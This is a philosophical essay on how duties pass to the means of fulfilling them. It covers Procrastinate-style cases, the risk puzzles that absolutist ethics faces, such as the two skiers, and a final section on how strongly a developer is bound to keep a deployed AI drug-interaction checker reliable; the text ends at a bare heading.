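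Even stranger, if we combine the weak principles for necessary and for sufficient means, a reason to do one thing gives us a reason to do anything. Suppose Kenny has a reason to bake a cake. He can't bake one without making it true that he either bakes a cake or burns down the kitchen, so the first principle gives him a reason to make that true. Burning down the kitchen is sufficient to make it true, so the second principle gives him a reason to burn down the kitchen.

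Kiesewetter and Gertken avoid such results by letting only "final" reasons, those that aren't themselves instrumental, pass to means. Kenny's final reason is to bake both things, and baking a giant loaf is not a means to that. Similarly, a hospital has to pass inspections to keep its equipment safe, and bribing the inspector would be a sufficient means to passing. But the duty to keep patients safe gives nobody a reason to offer the bribe, because bribery doesn't make patients safer.

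### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known objection to Ought Necessity comes from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate has been asked to review a book and ought to do it, which requires accepting the commission. But even if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that she probably will write it. Dispatch clearly ought to accept, but it is much less clear that Procrastinate should.

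Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought to decline. This makes them actualists, who think what someone ought to do now can depend on what she will do later. Possibilists think it depends only on what she could do later, so they say Procrastinate ought to accept.

Benjamin Kiesewetter defended Ought Necessity in a 2015 paper, "Instrumental Normativity". He discusses a similar case from Broome, in which you ought to see your doctor today and have to take the day off work to do so, but if you take the day off you will just sit at home feeling anxious. Kiesewetter argues that you still ought to take it off.

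Kiesewetter's first argument concerns the "ought" that settles what to do. If you believe that you ought, in this sense, to do something, rationality commits you to intending it. Suppose the actualist is right that you ought to see the doctor and also ought to go to work, even though you can't do both. If you believed both truths, you would have to either intend two things you knew to be incompatible or fail to intend something you thought you ought to do. Either would be irrational. Kiesewetter thinks that believing the truth about what you ought to do can't force you to be irrational, so it must always be possible to do everything you ought to do.

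His second argument is that a reason to do one thing is an equally strong reason against anything incompatible with it. For instance, a good reason to go to the Radiohead concert is a good reason not to go to the Portishead concert on the same night. Likewise, your reasons to see the doctor count just as strongly against going to work. If what you ought to do is whatever you have most reason to do, Ought Necessity follows.

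Kiesewetter still has to explain why taking the day off and worrying at home seems like such a bad idea. He suggests that you are also under a wide-scope requirement to make sure that, if you won't see the doctor, you don't take the day off. Someone who takes the day off without seeing the doctor breaches this requirement too.

White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that you are equally required to make sure that you wear a tinfoil hat if you won't see the doctor. You ought to see the doctor, and going would make every conditional of the form "if you won't see the doctor, then..." true, so you ought to make each of them true. Kiesewetter's requirement would therefore hold even if staying at home were better than going to work, for example because you were contagious. It can't explain why a wasted day off is bad. You also couldn't arrange for someone to stop you taking the day off,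 since on Kiesewetter's view that would prevent you from doing something you ought to do.

White answers the first argument by saying that believing the truth doesn't make you irrational in these cases. You ought to go to work only because you won't go to the doctor, though you know you should. If you firmly intended to go to the doctor, it would no longer be true that you ought to go to work, so you are never rationally required to have both intentions at once. White thinks two requirements can conflict when one of them applies only because you won't meet the other.

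Kiesewetter has since argued that the objections to his view fail, but White's position on the doctor seems stronger. A friend who knew you well would probably tell you to keep the appointment or, if you really won't, to at least go to work. But this view seems to reward unreliability. If Procrastinate's laziness means he needn't accept, a father might say that he needn't buy a train ticket to visit his sick daughter because he knows he would spend the evening in a bar.

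But the father still ought to buy the ticket and go. His prediction affects only whether he ought to buy a ticket he won't use. It doesn't excuse him for staying away, since he could make it false by going. So the full force of a duty passes to the whole course of action that would fulfil it, but to a single step only if the other steps will follow.

### When there is more than one way

Most duties can be fulfilled in several ways, but the necessity principles apply only to means that someone cannot do without. Some philosophers therefore accept what Kiesewetter and Gertken call Liberal Transmission, on which a final reason to do something is a reason to take *any* means to it. Kiesewetter and Gertken object that this creates far too many reasons. Suppose a president has a mild headache, which he could end by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds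 of thousands of other people. Liberal Transmission implies that he has a reason to launch the missile.

Schroeder would say that this reason, like the reason to eat your car, is real but too weak to be worth mentioning. Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that the reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings far outweigh the reason to save one other, yet it sounds natural to say that there is a reason to save the one. Schroeder could reply that saving a single painting is usually worth considering, while launching the missile never is. Kiesewetter and Gertken's better argument is that even if we agree beforehand that "a reason" need not matter to the decision, it still sounds false that the headache gives the president a reason to launch the missile.

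Their own proposal is that someone with a final reason to do something has a reason to take *some* means to it, and perhaps a reason to take the best means, but not a reason for each particular means. On their view, if you have a reason to buy milk, buying brand A is a way of doing what you have reason to do, though nothing favours brand A in particular. They compare this to Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay. The ass had a decisive reason to eat one of the piles, though no decisive reason to choose either one over the other.

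Suppose someone is stranded on an island miles away, and you could get there by boat or by an exhausting swim of several hours. There seems to be more reason to swim than to do nothing, which might suggest that there is a reason to swim. Kiesewetter and Gertken instead explain the difference by the reason to take some means or other, which counts against doing nothing. Swimming is then preferable to doing nothing, even if nothing specifically favours it over the boat.

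If this is right, a duty's strictness also passes to the alternative means as a group. Someone who must carry out a rescue fails if she uses none of them, but not merely because she swims instead of taking the boat, provided she gets there in time.

*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) raises a related problem about ends. It argues that deriving instrumental reasons directly from the reasons for an end has unacceptable implications when someone has several permissible options. For instance, a woman who could reasonably become a nurse or open a bakery might seem to have a reason to buy a commercial oven even after she has chosen nursing. The paper's solution is that an instrumental reason is a reason to take the means *for the sake of* the end. The problem is less serious for duties, because their ends aren't optional, but the solution also fits them less well. If the ferry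 operator services her lifeboats purely for the insurer's discount, her passengers are just as safe, and she still seems to have done what her duty to them required.

### The chance that a means will help

Kiesewetter and Gertken leave open how much of a reason's weight passes to the means. In "Instrumental Reasons" (2018), Niko Kolodny proposes that this depends on probability. An action is a means if there is some probability that it will help bring about the end, and a low probability makes for a weak reason. He accepts that someone who wants to be rich has some reason to buy a lottery ticket, though a very weak one.

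The word "help" rules out actions that are merely correlated with the end. In Kolodny's example, a boxer makes a small movement, a tell, whenever he is about to throw a punch. He is more likely to land a punch when he makes the movement, but the movement doesn't help him land it.

Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, argues that what matters is how much an action raises the probability of the end. Suppose a rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and an interceptor already in the air has a 50% chance of stopping it. You can do one more thing:

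- Fire a second interceptor, which has a 50% chance of hitting if the first one misses. This raises the chance of stopping the warhead to 75%.
- Send an electromagnetic pulse, which has a 40% chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor arrives. This raises the chance to 70%.

The pulse has a 40% chance of helping and the second interceptor only 25%, because it can help only if the first one misses. Kolodny's condition therefore seems to favour the pulse, although the second interceptor is more likely to save the city. Bedke grants that Kolodny may have a broader sense of "help" in mind. But if Kolodny doesn't, Bedke is surely right, because it doesn't matter to the people under the warhead which device saves them.

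To measure how much a means raises the probability of an end, we need a baseline. Kolodny objected to using the end's current probability, because then the likelier you are to take the means anyway, the less reason you have to take it. If a student is certain to revise, for example, her chance of passing already includes the revision, which therefore adds nothing. We can avoid this by comparing her chance of passing if she revises with her chance if she doesn't. Bedke prefers to measure from the option that makes the end least likely. If someone has a 75% chance of finishing a paper at home, 50% in the park and 25% at the cinema, then staying home gets half the weight of finishing the paper, going to the park gets a quarter and going to the cinema gets none.

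Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, proposes a ratio instead. If 80% of people who lose weight have been exercising, and so have 60% of people who don't, the ratio is 80 to 60, or about 1.3. An action counts as a means if its ratio is above 1. He considers it an advantage that buying a lottery ticket doesn't count as a means to getting rich, because 0.1% of rich people got their money from a lottery while 30% of everyone else has bought tickets. But the first figure leaves out rich people who bought losing tickets. If we count them, the ratio is above 1, because buying a ticket makes a person very slightly more likely to be rich. The ratio also doesn't show what share of an end's weight a means should get.

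### A simple model

The following model is a simplification, but it shows what most of these cases have in common:

weight of the means = weight of the end × (chance of achieving the end with the means − chance without it)

An end cannot be achieved without a necessary means, but the means gets the end's full weight only if taking it also makes success nearly certain. A sufficient means guarantees the end, so it gets the full weight only if the end would almost certainly fail without it.

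Suppose writing the book review has a weight of 100, and that Procrastinate has a 5% chance of writing it if he accepts, while Dispatch has a 95% chance. Accepting then has a weight of 5 for him and 95 for her. If an accepted review that never arrives does the journal 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 19 if Procrastinate accepts and 1 if Dispatch does, so only Dispatch should accept. If we treat "accept and write the review" as a single option, it has a weight of 100 for both of them. Bedke handles similar cases this way, which agrees with what White's view implies about the doctor.

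The model also accounts for a case in which a second drug is superfluous. A doctor is sure to give Drug 1, which will relieve a patient's pain. Drug 2 would neutralise Drug 1 and then recombine with it into a third drug that relieves the pain just as well. Drug 2 would therefore help to cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, because any drawback, however small, would be decisive against it. The model implies the same, since the patient's chance of relief is 100% with or without Drug 2.

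### Three alarms

Suppose a hospital has a duty, with a weight of 1,000, to notice when a patient's heart stops. Three alarms monitor the patient. Each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody would notice without an alarm. All three fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the hospital notices 99.9% of the time. If the hospital removes one alarm, the other two both fail 1% of the time, and the chance of noticing falls to 99%.

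Each alarm therefore adds 0.9 percentage points and inherits a weight of 9. Together, the three alarms raise the chance from zero to 99.9%, so the set inherits a weight of 999. Adding the separate weights would be a mistake and would give only 27. An alarm's weight depends on what else is working. If the alarms are installed one at a time, the first has a weight of 900, the second 90 and the third 9, for a total of 999.

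Suppose three technicians each look after one alarm, that servicing an alarm takes 10 units of effort, and that an unserviced alarm never works. Each technician may reason that the other two alarms will be fine, so servicing hers would take 10 units and gain only 9. If all three reason this way, they save 30 units and the hospital loses 999, because each was wrong about the other alarms. If one alarm is out of action, each of the other two is worth 90, and if two are out, the last one is worth 900. A technician therefore can't tell how much depends on her alarm unless she knows the state of the other two.

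The model also assumes that the alarms fail independently. If they all run from a single power supply, cutting it would reduce the chance of noticing from 99.9% to zero, so the power supply alone inherits 999, as much as the whole set of alarms.

Since the model needs a finite weight for the end, it doesn't apply as it stands to an absolute duty.

### When a means binds as strongly as the duty

A means can be as binding as the duty it serves, but only under these conditions:

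1. The duty applies, and nothing defeats it. The costs and wrongs of all the necessary means, taken together, have to leave it standing.
2. There is no other acceptable way to fulfil it. If there is, the full force attaches to taking one of the ways.
3. Taking the means makes success nearly certain, given what the person and everyone else will go on to do.
4. The means serves the duty itself, and not merely some other means to it.

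Annabel's shopping meets all four conditions if nobody else will feed the child and she will cook what she buys. If a grandmother brings meals every day, the second condition fails, and Annabel only has to make sure the child gets fed one way or another.

When the conditions hold, the terms for release from the duty also apply to the means. Annabel's requirement to buy food ends only when her duty to feed the child ends, or when someone finds another way to feed the child.

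## Do absolute duties stay absolute when the outcome is uncertain?

Suppose the ferry operator's duty not to cause her passengers' deaths had infinite weight. Any precaution that made a death even slightly less likely would then have infinite weight too, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. She would have to keep adding lifeboats and eventually stop sailing. Hardly anyone thinks her duty demands this, but philosophers who believe in absolute duties need to explain why it doesn't, which is hard because nearly every act carries some chance of killing someone.

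### Duties that yield and duties that don't

Absolutists hold that some kinds of act are never permissible, whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he didn't commit. Suppose a judge could prevent a riot that will kill thousands by convicting a man she knows to be innocent. On Anscombe's view, the judge must acquit him. The main objection is that thousands of people will die. Many people who think it is terrible to frame an innocent man can't believe that it would still be wrong no matter how many lives it saved.

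Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that the duty not to do them yields when enough is at stake. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, recommends such a view, on which only extreme circumstances can outweigh justice and individual rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a duty not to kill an innocent person that yields only if the killing would save at least 1,000 others.

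The obvious objection is that any such number is arbitrary. With a threshold of 1,000, it would be wrong to kill one person to save 999 but permissible to do it to save 1,000, and it is hard to see why the thousandth person makes the difference. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney also thinks that assigning finite weights to duties gives up most of what made deontology distinctive.

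### The two skiers

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argue that absolutists have nothing plausible to say about risk. They define an absolutist as someone who forbids a kind of act because of what it is, not because of how it compares with the alternatives. Without this restriction, even utilitarians would be absolutists, since they absolutely forbid doing less good than one could.

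If an absolutist forbade every act that has any chance of being a wrongful killing, it would be wrong to drive a friend to the airport, because you might hit a pedestrian. An absolute duty to keep promises, treated the same way, would make every act wrong, because there is always a tiny chance that you are breaking a promise you have forgotten. If the absolutist instead forbade only acts that are certain to be wrongful killings, the duty would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain.

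That leaves a limit somewhere in between. Suppose an absolutist forbids any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. In Jackson and Smith's case, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You believe you ought to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but must never shoot one who doesn't know he is endangering anyone. You think there is a 4% chance that the first skier is innocent and, independently, a 4% chance that the second is.

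Each shot is under the limit, so you may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that both are guilty is only 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. If you shoot both, there is a 7.84% chance that you kill at least one innocent person, which is over the limit.

The absolutist might answer that we should judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you could kill both skiers with one bullet. By that standard, firing it would be wrong, because this single act has a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, but firing two bullets would be fine. It is very hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

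Many absolutists, including Anscombe, would allow you to kill even an innocent person who threatens other people's lives, so they might not be worried about the skiers. Huemer therefore prefers the example of criminal trials. Any court that convicts people on less than certainty will sometimes punish the innocent. If every conviction carries an independent 4% chance of error, then after 17 convictions the court has more likely than not punished someone innocent.

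The absolutist seems to deny a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if it is fine to do A whether or not you do B, and fine to do B whether or not you do A, then it is fine to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but that explodes if you cut both. Shooting one skier doesn't seem to affect shooting the other in this way.

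An absolutist could say that the 5% limit covers both shots together, so the first shot uses up most of it. You could then shoot the second skier only if the chance that he was innocent was about 1% or less. Huemer finds this implausible in the case of juries. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent would need to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure. If the limit applied to a whole country's courts, even courts that convicted only when the chance of innocence was one in 20,000 would exceed it after just over a thousand convictions.

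### Counting the risk to each person separately

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the limit by basing the duty on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the chance that he is innocent and you will kill him, but not to the risk to the other skier. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongfully killed, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Courts may also convict thousands of people if the evidence against each is strong enough.

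The problem returns when the risks fall on the same person. Suppose a man is the defendant in two unrelated trials, with a 4% chance in each that he is innocent. If he is convicted in both, he has a 7.84% chance of being wrongly punished at least once. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer, so this would still be progress.

His other objection is more serious. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. The limit forbids shooting the brother but allows the missile, because nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% chance of death.

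Aboodi and his co-authors could add that it is also wrong to do something certain to kill an innocent person, whoever that turns out to be. But this rule would still permit Joe to use a missile with a 1% chance of failing to launch. To rule that out, they would need a limit on the total risk, which would bring back the problem of the two skiers.

Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), a reply to Jackson and Smith, also defends a version of the limit, according to Tarsney. Any version must specify whether the limit applies to single acts, whole series of acts or the people at risk, and each choice has implausible results in some of these cases.

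### Where could a limit come from?

Besides dealing with the skiers case, absolutists have to explain why the limit should be 5% rather than 4% or 6%. Tarsney tries to derive a limit from a principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level.

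In his example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend called Petunia paint her house at the same time. You can't reach her to ask. Suppose the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5, while keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, helping Petunia dominates going to the game:

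- Both options give you a 50% chance of an outcome worth at least 20.
- Helping is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that.
- Only helping gives you any chance of keeping a promise.

If the chance that you promised is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and helping has a 49% chance, so helping no longer dominates. The limit is therefore 50%, which Tarsney didn't have to pick by intuition.

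But a limit of 50% is far too lax for serious duties. As Tarsney acknowledges, no absolutist wants a judge to stop worrying about punishing an innocent person when the chance of innocence falls from 51% to 49%. He answers that stochastic dominance sets only a minimum level of caution, and that absolutists may have other grounds for requiring more. Absolutists would then have to use those grounds to explain why the limit is 5%.

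Tarsney deals with the skiers by treating each decision separately. Shooting both skiers with one bullet is still two choices, because you could have shot either one alone. But if you could only shoot both or neither, there would be just one choice, and it would be over the limit. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them one at a time. He admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but he thinks an absolutist has to accept something at least as strange. His argument for this is a chain of small steps:

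1. A person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others for certain.
2. So a thousand people may each do this independently, with different victims and different groups to save.
3. So one person may do it a thousand times over the course of her life.
4. So she may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. So she may press one master button that has the same effect.
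6. So she may press the master button even if there are no separate buttons.
7. So she may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. So she may press it even if she knows their names.

She would then be knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist says is never permissible. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is already 99.996% at step 2, so the later steps barely raise it.

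Tarsney thinks the absolutist should resist step 6. The view that Aboodi and his co-authors defend would instead stop the chain at step 8. Each of the thousand targets faces only a 1% risk of death until she learns the names, when ten of them come to face certain death. But this view would allow her to press the button as long as she is careful not to find out who the ten are.

### Capping the value of what is gained

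Threshold deontologists don't have this problem. If a duty yields at 1,000 lives, they can count a 4% chance of breaching it as 40 lives. Each skier threatens only ten people, so you may not shoot either one. Surprisingly, this makes the duty stricter about the skiers than an absolute duty with a 5% limit, which would allow either shot alone. If each skier had a 0.5% chance of being innocent, each shot would count as 5 lives against 10, and both together as 10 against 20, so you could shoot one or both. Two permissible shots don't become wrong together, because the risks and the benefits add up in the same way.

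Absolutists can't do the same calculation with an infinite weight. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, point out that if lives were infinitely more important than minor ailments, no number of ailments could outweigh even the smallest risk to a life. They call this result untenable. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can use ordinary expected value if they cap the value of lesser goods. Their example is the claim that you should always save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. If each further headache matters a little less than the one before, the total can stay below the value of a life and still outweigh a small risk to one.

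The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to killing. Suppose the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many lives you save, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. It is then always wrong to do something that is certain to kill an innocent person. It is also always wrong to run a risk above 10%, but you may run a smaller risk if you save enough lives. Setting the loss at 2,000 lowers this maximum to 5%.

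But this doesn't solve the problem of the two skiers. Suppose saving ten people is worth 90 and saving twenty is worth 99. Shooting one skier carries a 4% chance of a loss of 2,000, which counts as 80, so you may shoot either one. Shooting both gains 99, but the risk counts as 160, so that is wrong. Huemer's principle still holds, because each shot is permissible only if you don't take the other. But you would have to let ten people die because you had already saved ten others.

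The cap also seems much more plausible for headaches than for lives. The millionth headache may add almost nothing to the case for a headache cure. But the duty Jackson and Smith discuss forbids killing one person to save many others, and most people don't think someone's life matters less because a million people are also in danger.

### Comparing the alternatives

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach argues that Jackson and Smith are right about the absolutism they define but not about absolutism in general. He proves that no theory that judges an act by its own features alone can do all of the following: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks of wrongdoing, forbid some acts that aren't certain to be wrong, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. Such a theory has to set a limit on risk, and small permissible risks can add up to the same total risk as a forbidden act.

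Absolutists can avoid this result by comparing an act with its alternatives. For example, they could absolutely forbid any act that doesn't minimize wrongdoing. But if this means you must always reduce the chance of killing an innocent person, no matter what you give up to do so, the ferry operator must again keep buying lifeboats. In *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), Lee-Stronach avoids this by also ignoring sufficiently small probabilities.

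Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities has serious drawbacks, partly because the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we ignore any chance below one in 1,000, and a firework has a one in 10,000 chance of killing each of fifty spectators. We would ignore the risk to each spectator considered separately, but not the roughly one in 200 chance that the firework kills someone.

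### Intended killing

Absolutists have a better answer if they limit the duty to *intentional* killing. Someone who drives a friend to the airport may kill a pedestrian, but she isn't trying to. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect even when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. People usually know what they are trying to do, even when they don't know what will happen. So an absolutist could forbid any chance of intentionally killing an innocent person without forbidding people to drive.

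Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain even of their own intentions, since some intentions may be unconscious. Huemer thinks the absolutist can deal with this by forbidding only conscious intentions. He is more worried about cases like that of the skiers, in which you fully intend to kill someone but don't know whether that person is innocent.

The duty can't be limited to people who aim at killing someone *innocent*. Huemer imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says that he didn't care whether the inhabitants were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. This is plainly no defence. The duty must therefore also apply when someone intentionally kills people he has good reason to think are innocent, so we have to ask how good the reason must be.

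An absolutist could answer that any chance that the person is innocent is enough to forbid the act. This would be absurd as a rule about risk in general, but as a rule about intentional killing, it only commits him to something like pacifism. He couldn't shoot the skiers, support the death penalty or fight in most wars. That is a lot to give up, and twenty people would die in the avalanches, but some people do live by such a rule. It would also block the first step of Tarsney's argument, at least when the killing is intentional. The answer is much less attractive for punishment, since courts could never punish anyone if any chance of innocence ruled it out.

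Absolutists who aren't pacifists still need a limit, but it matters mainly to soldiers, police officers and others who may have to kill people on purpose. Uncertainty gives an absolutist little trouble when nobody doubts the victim's innocence. He can say that a surgeon must never kill a healthy patient for organs, whether they would save five people or five thousand, though he still faces the old objection about the number of deaths.

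### Risks that nobody intends

The ferry operator doesn't intend anyone's death, so she complies with a ban on intentional killing even if her lifeboats are full of holes. If she has a duty to protect her passengers, it must be a duty about risk, such as a limit on the risk she may impose or a requirement to take precautions.

We might set a strict limit of a one in a million chance of a death on each ferry crossing, and even say that no profit could justify exceeding it. But someone has to choose one in a million rather than one in ten million, and a sensible person would weigh the extra safety against higher fares and cancelled sailings. Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This fits the ferry quite well, since the islanders who run the risk also need the boat.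 But in *Morality Under Risk* (2018), Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson doesn't explain what makes a risk part of such a system. In any case, we have to know how much the system benefits people before we can tell whether the risk is acceptable.

A duty to take precautions seems more promising for the absolutist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who recklessly endangers another person may wrong her even if, by luck, no harm results. This is one reason to doubt that duties under risk are a matter of expected value. Tenenbaum looks for an alternative in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. An absolutist could say that recklessly endangering people is never permissible, whatever the gain.

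Whether an act is reckless depends on why the person does it. A boat operator who sails with a lifeboat out of service is reckless if she does it for a day's fares, but not if she does it because a wildfire has reached the village. Nothing outweighs the duty not to be reckless, but only because deciding whether she is reckless already involves weighing the danger against her reasons for sailing.

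Either way, her duty to reduce the risk has a finite weight. An instrumental requirement could weigh as much if it served a sufficiently important aim, though she could still escape that requirement by giving up the aim.

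## How strongly is a developer bound to keep a deployed AI system reliable?

The ferry operator services her lifeboats to keep her passengers alive, and the requirement to service them gets most of its force from that end. A company also keeps an AI system reliable for the sake of some end, but that end is less obvious. A developer that sells pharmacies a system for detecting dangerous drug combinations in prescriptions might maintain it to protect its sales, to help the pharmacists, to keep patients from being poisoned, or because the pharmacies now depend on it. How strongly the developer is bound depends on which of these reasons we consider, and the differences are clearest if we imagine that the developer stops caring.

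### Reliable systems can be unsafe

The International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, a standard glossary for engineers, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. So "the checker is 99.9% reliable" means very little without saying what counts as a failure, over what period, and in what sort of pharmacy. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that such a claim needs evidence, which may no longer hold once the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools. A developer therefore can't fully meet the requirement before launch and must keep meeting it afterward.

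Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has long argued that reliability and safety are different properties. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. As the craft came down, its legs unfolded and probably sent a brief false signal, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines in mid-air. Every part had done what it was supposed to do. Conversely, an operator who ignores the official procedure is unreliable, but she may prevent an accident if the procedure is dangerous.

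The pharmacy's checker could become more reliable but less safe. Suppose that in every 1,000 prescriptions it crashes nine times, leaving the pharmacist to check by hand, and wrongly clears a dangerous combination once. The developer then makes it guess instead of crashing, and eight of the nine guesses are right. Total failures fall from ten to two, but dangerous failures rise from one to two.

Pan and colleagues would count the failures differently, because they treat a system as having succeeded if it stops and hands over to a person when it can't support an answer. If the crashes were deliberate stops of this kind, the old version would have one failure and the new version two, and the change would make the checker less reliable as well as less safe. A good definition of failure can bring reliability closer to safety, but someone has to include the dangers in it, which nobody had done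 for the lander.

This limits how much force a duty not to harm can give to the requirement of reliability. A duty gives force to a means only as far as the means serves that duty, so a duty not to harm supports greater reliability only where that makes harm less likely. It gives the developer no reason to make a system guess where it would otherwise crash, and hardly any reason to fix a crash that merely annoys people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. An agent can behave consistently, cope well with disruptions and accurately estimate its chances of success while pursuing goals its user never wanted.

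### The developer's ends and the users' ends

Developers have selfish reasons to keep their systems working. Air Canada denied liability when its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information, and lost the case. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, published on the Blog of the APA, the consultant Alexandra Frye mentions this case and warns that customers blame the brand they know, whichever supplier wrote the software. She also expects companies that supervise their AI well to earn trust. A developer that intends to earn trust, and knows it must repair the checker to do so, is incoherent if it doesn't intend to make the repair.

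But this requirement disappears if the developer stops caring about its reputation. A company that is about to leave the pharmacy business may lose little by neglecting the system for a year. Even a company that cares a great deal about its reputation only needs to *look* reliable. If nine in ten of the patients harmed by the checker's mistakes never find out why they fell ill, preventing ten injuries spares the developer the reputational damage of only one.

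Users have their own purposes, most of which require systems that work. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study by the AI company Anthropic of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. In order that pharmacists dispense drugs safely, the developer of the drug checker they use ought to keep it reliable. On Finlay's theory, this can be true whatever the developer wants.

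The pharmacists' aims give them a reason to buy a reliable checker, or to switch to another if this one gets worse, but it doesn't follow that the developer has a reason to keep it reliable. The pharmacists still have their reason if the developer loses interest. For the developer to have one too, it must either care about the pharmacists or have some duty to them. A user's purpose isn't enough to create that duty, because some users have terrible purposes. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write to his victims needs it to be reliable as much as anyone, and nobody owes him that. Where the purpose is good, the developer probably has some reason to help, as anyone would, but this reason is slack, meaning that the developer could reasonably spend the money on something else.

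### Harm and reliance

The duty not to harm people doesn't depend on whether the developer cares about them. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, explains how an activity can create such a duty. Everyone who drives, for example, must guard against accidents. If a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, he isn't to blame, but Kiener thinks he must still answer to the parents by explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care. Shrugging it off as bad luck would be appalling. Kiener applies the same idea to an autonomous lorry and concludes that many people may have to answer for an accident, including the engineers and the team that tested the software.

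A patient whose pharmacy uses the checker didn't choose it and may not know it exists. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue that people who decide what risks an AI system poses are responsible for those risks to the people who depend on their decisions. They also accept that imposing a risk can wrong people it doesn't harm, so a developer that neglects the checker may have wronged patients who never fall ill.

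The duty not to harm patients remains in full even if the developer stops caring about them. But it isn't clear how far this duty covers the checker's mistakes, because Kiener's view requires that a person caused the harm. When the checker misses a dangerous combination of drugs, a doctor has prescribed them, and the patient would have received the same drugs if the checker had never existed and the pharmacist hadn't noticed the problem. The developer's role looks more like failing to rescue someone than like running her over.

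People's reliance on the checker changes the case. Suppose pharmacists who check by hand catch 95 of every 100 dangerous combinations. The checker catches 99, so the pharmacies stop checking by hand. Then a careless update reduces the figure to 90. Ten of every 100 dangerous combinations now reach patients, twice as many as before the pharmacies installed the system. The developer can't say that it merely failed to help, because without its product, pharmacists would have caught five of those ten.

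T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) explains what people owe to those who rely on them. Under one of its principles, someone who leads another person to expect something, whether on purpose or through carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent any significant loss she would suffer if it didn't happen, though a timely warning may be enough. A second, stricter principle explains promises. If one person deliberately assures another that he will do something, knowing that she wants the assurance, and each knows that the other understands this, he must do it unless she agrees otherwise or he has a special justification.

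People's reliance on a system doesn't by itself oblige its developer to keep it reliable. The people of Königsberg are said to have set their clocks by Kant's afternoon walk, but he wouldn't have wronged them by staying at home, because he hadn't invited them to depend on him. Similarly, a hobbyist who posts a free checker online and says that it is untested has given no assurance. But a developer whose sales staff tell pharmacies that they can stop checking by hand has come close to making a promise, and it would be hard to take that assurance back with small print saying that the system can make mistakes.

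This requirement also still applies if the developer stops caring, because the pharmacies relied on what the developer led them to expect, not on its good will. It also covers failures that a duty not to harm patients leaves out. A pharmacy that has cut its staff because of the checker will lose business if the checker crashes every afternoon, even if no patient is in danger. But the requirement extends only as far as the assurance did. A developer that promised to catch the 400 most common combinations hasn't broken its word when the checker misses a rare one, although it may still have a duty to warn people about the gap.

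### "If you want to be trusted" and "if you deploy"

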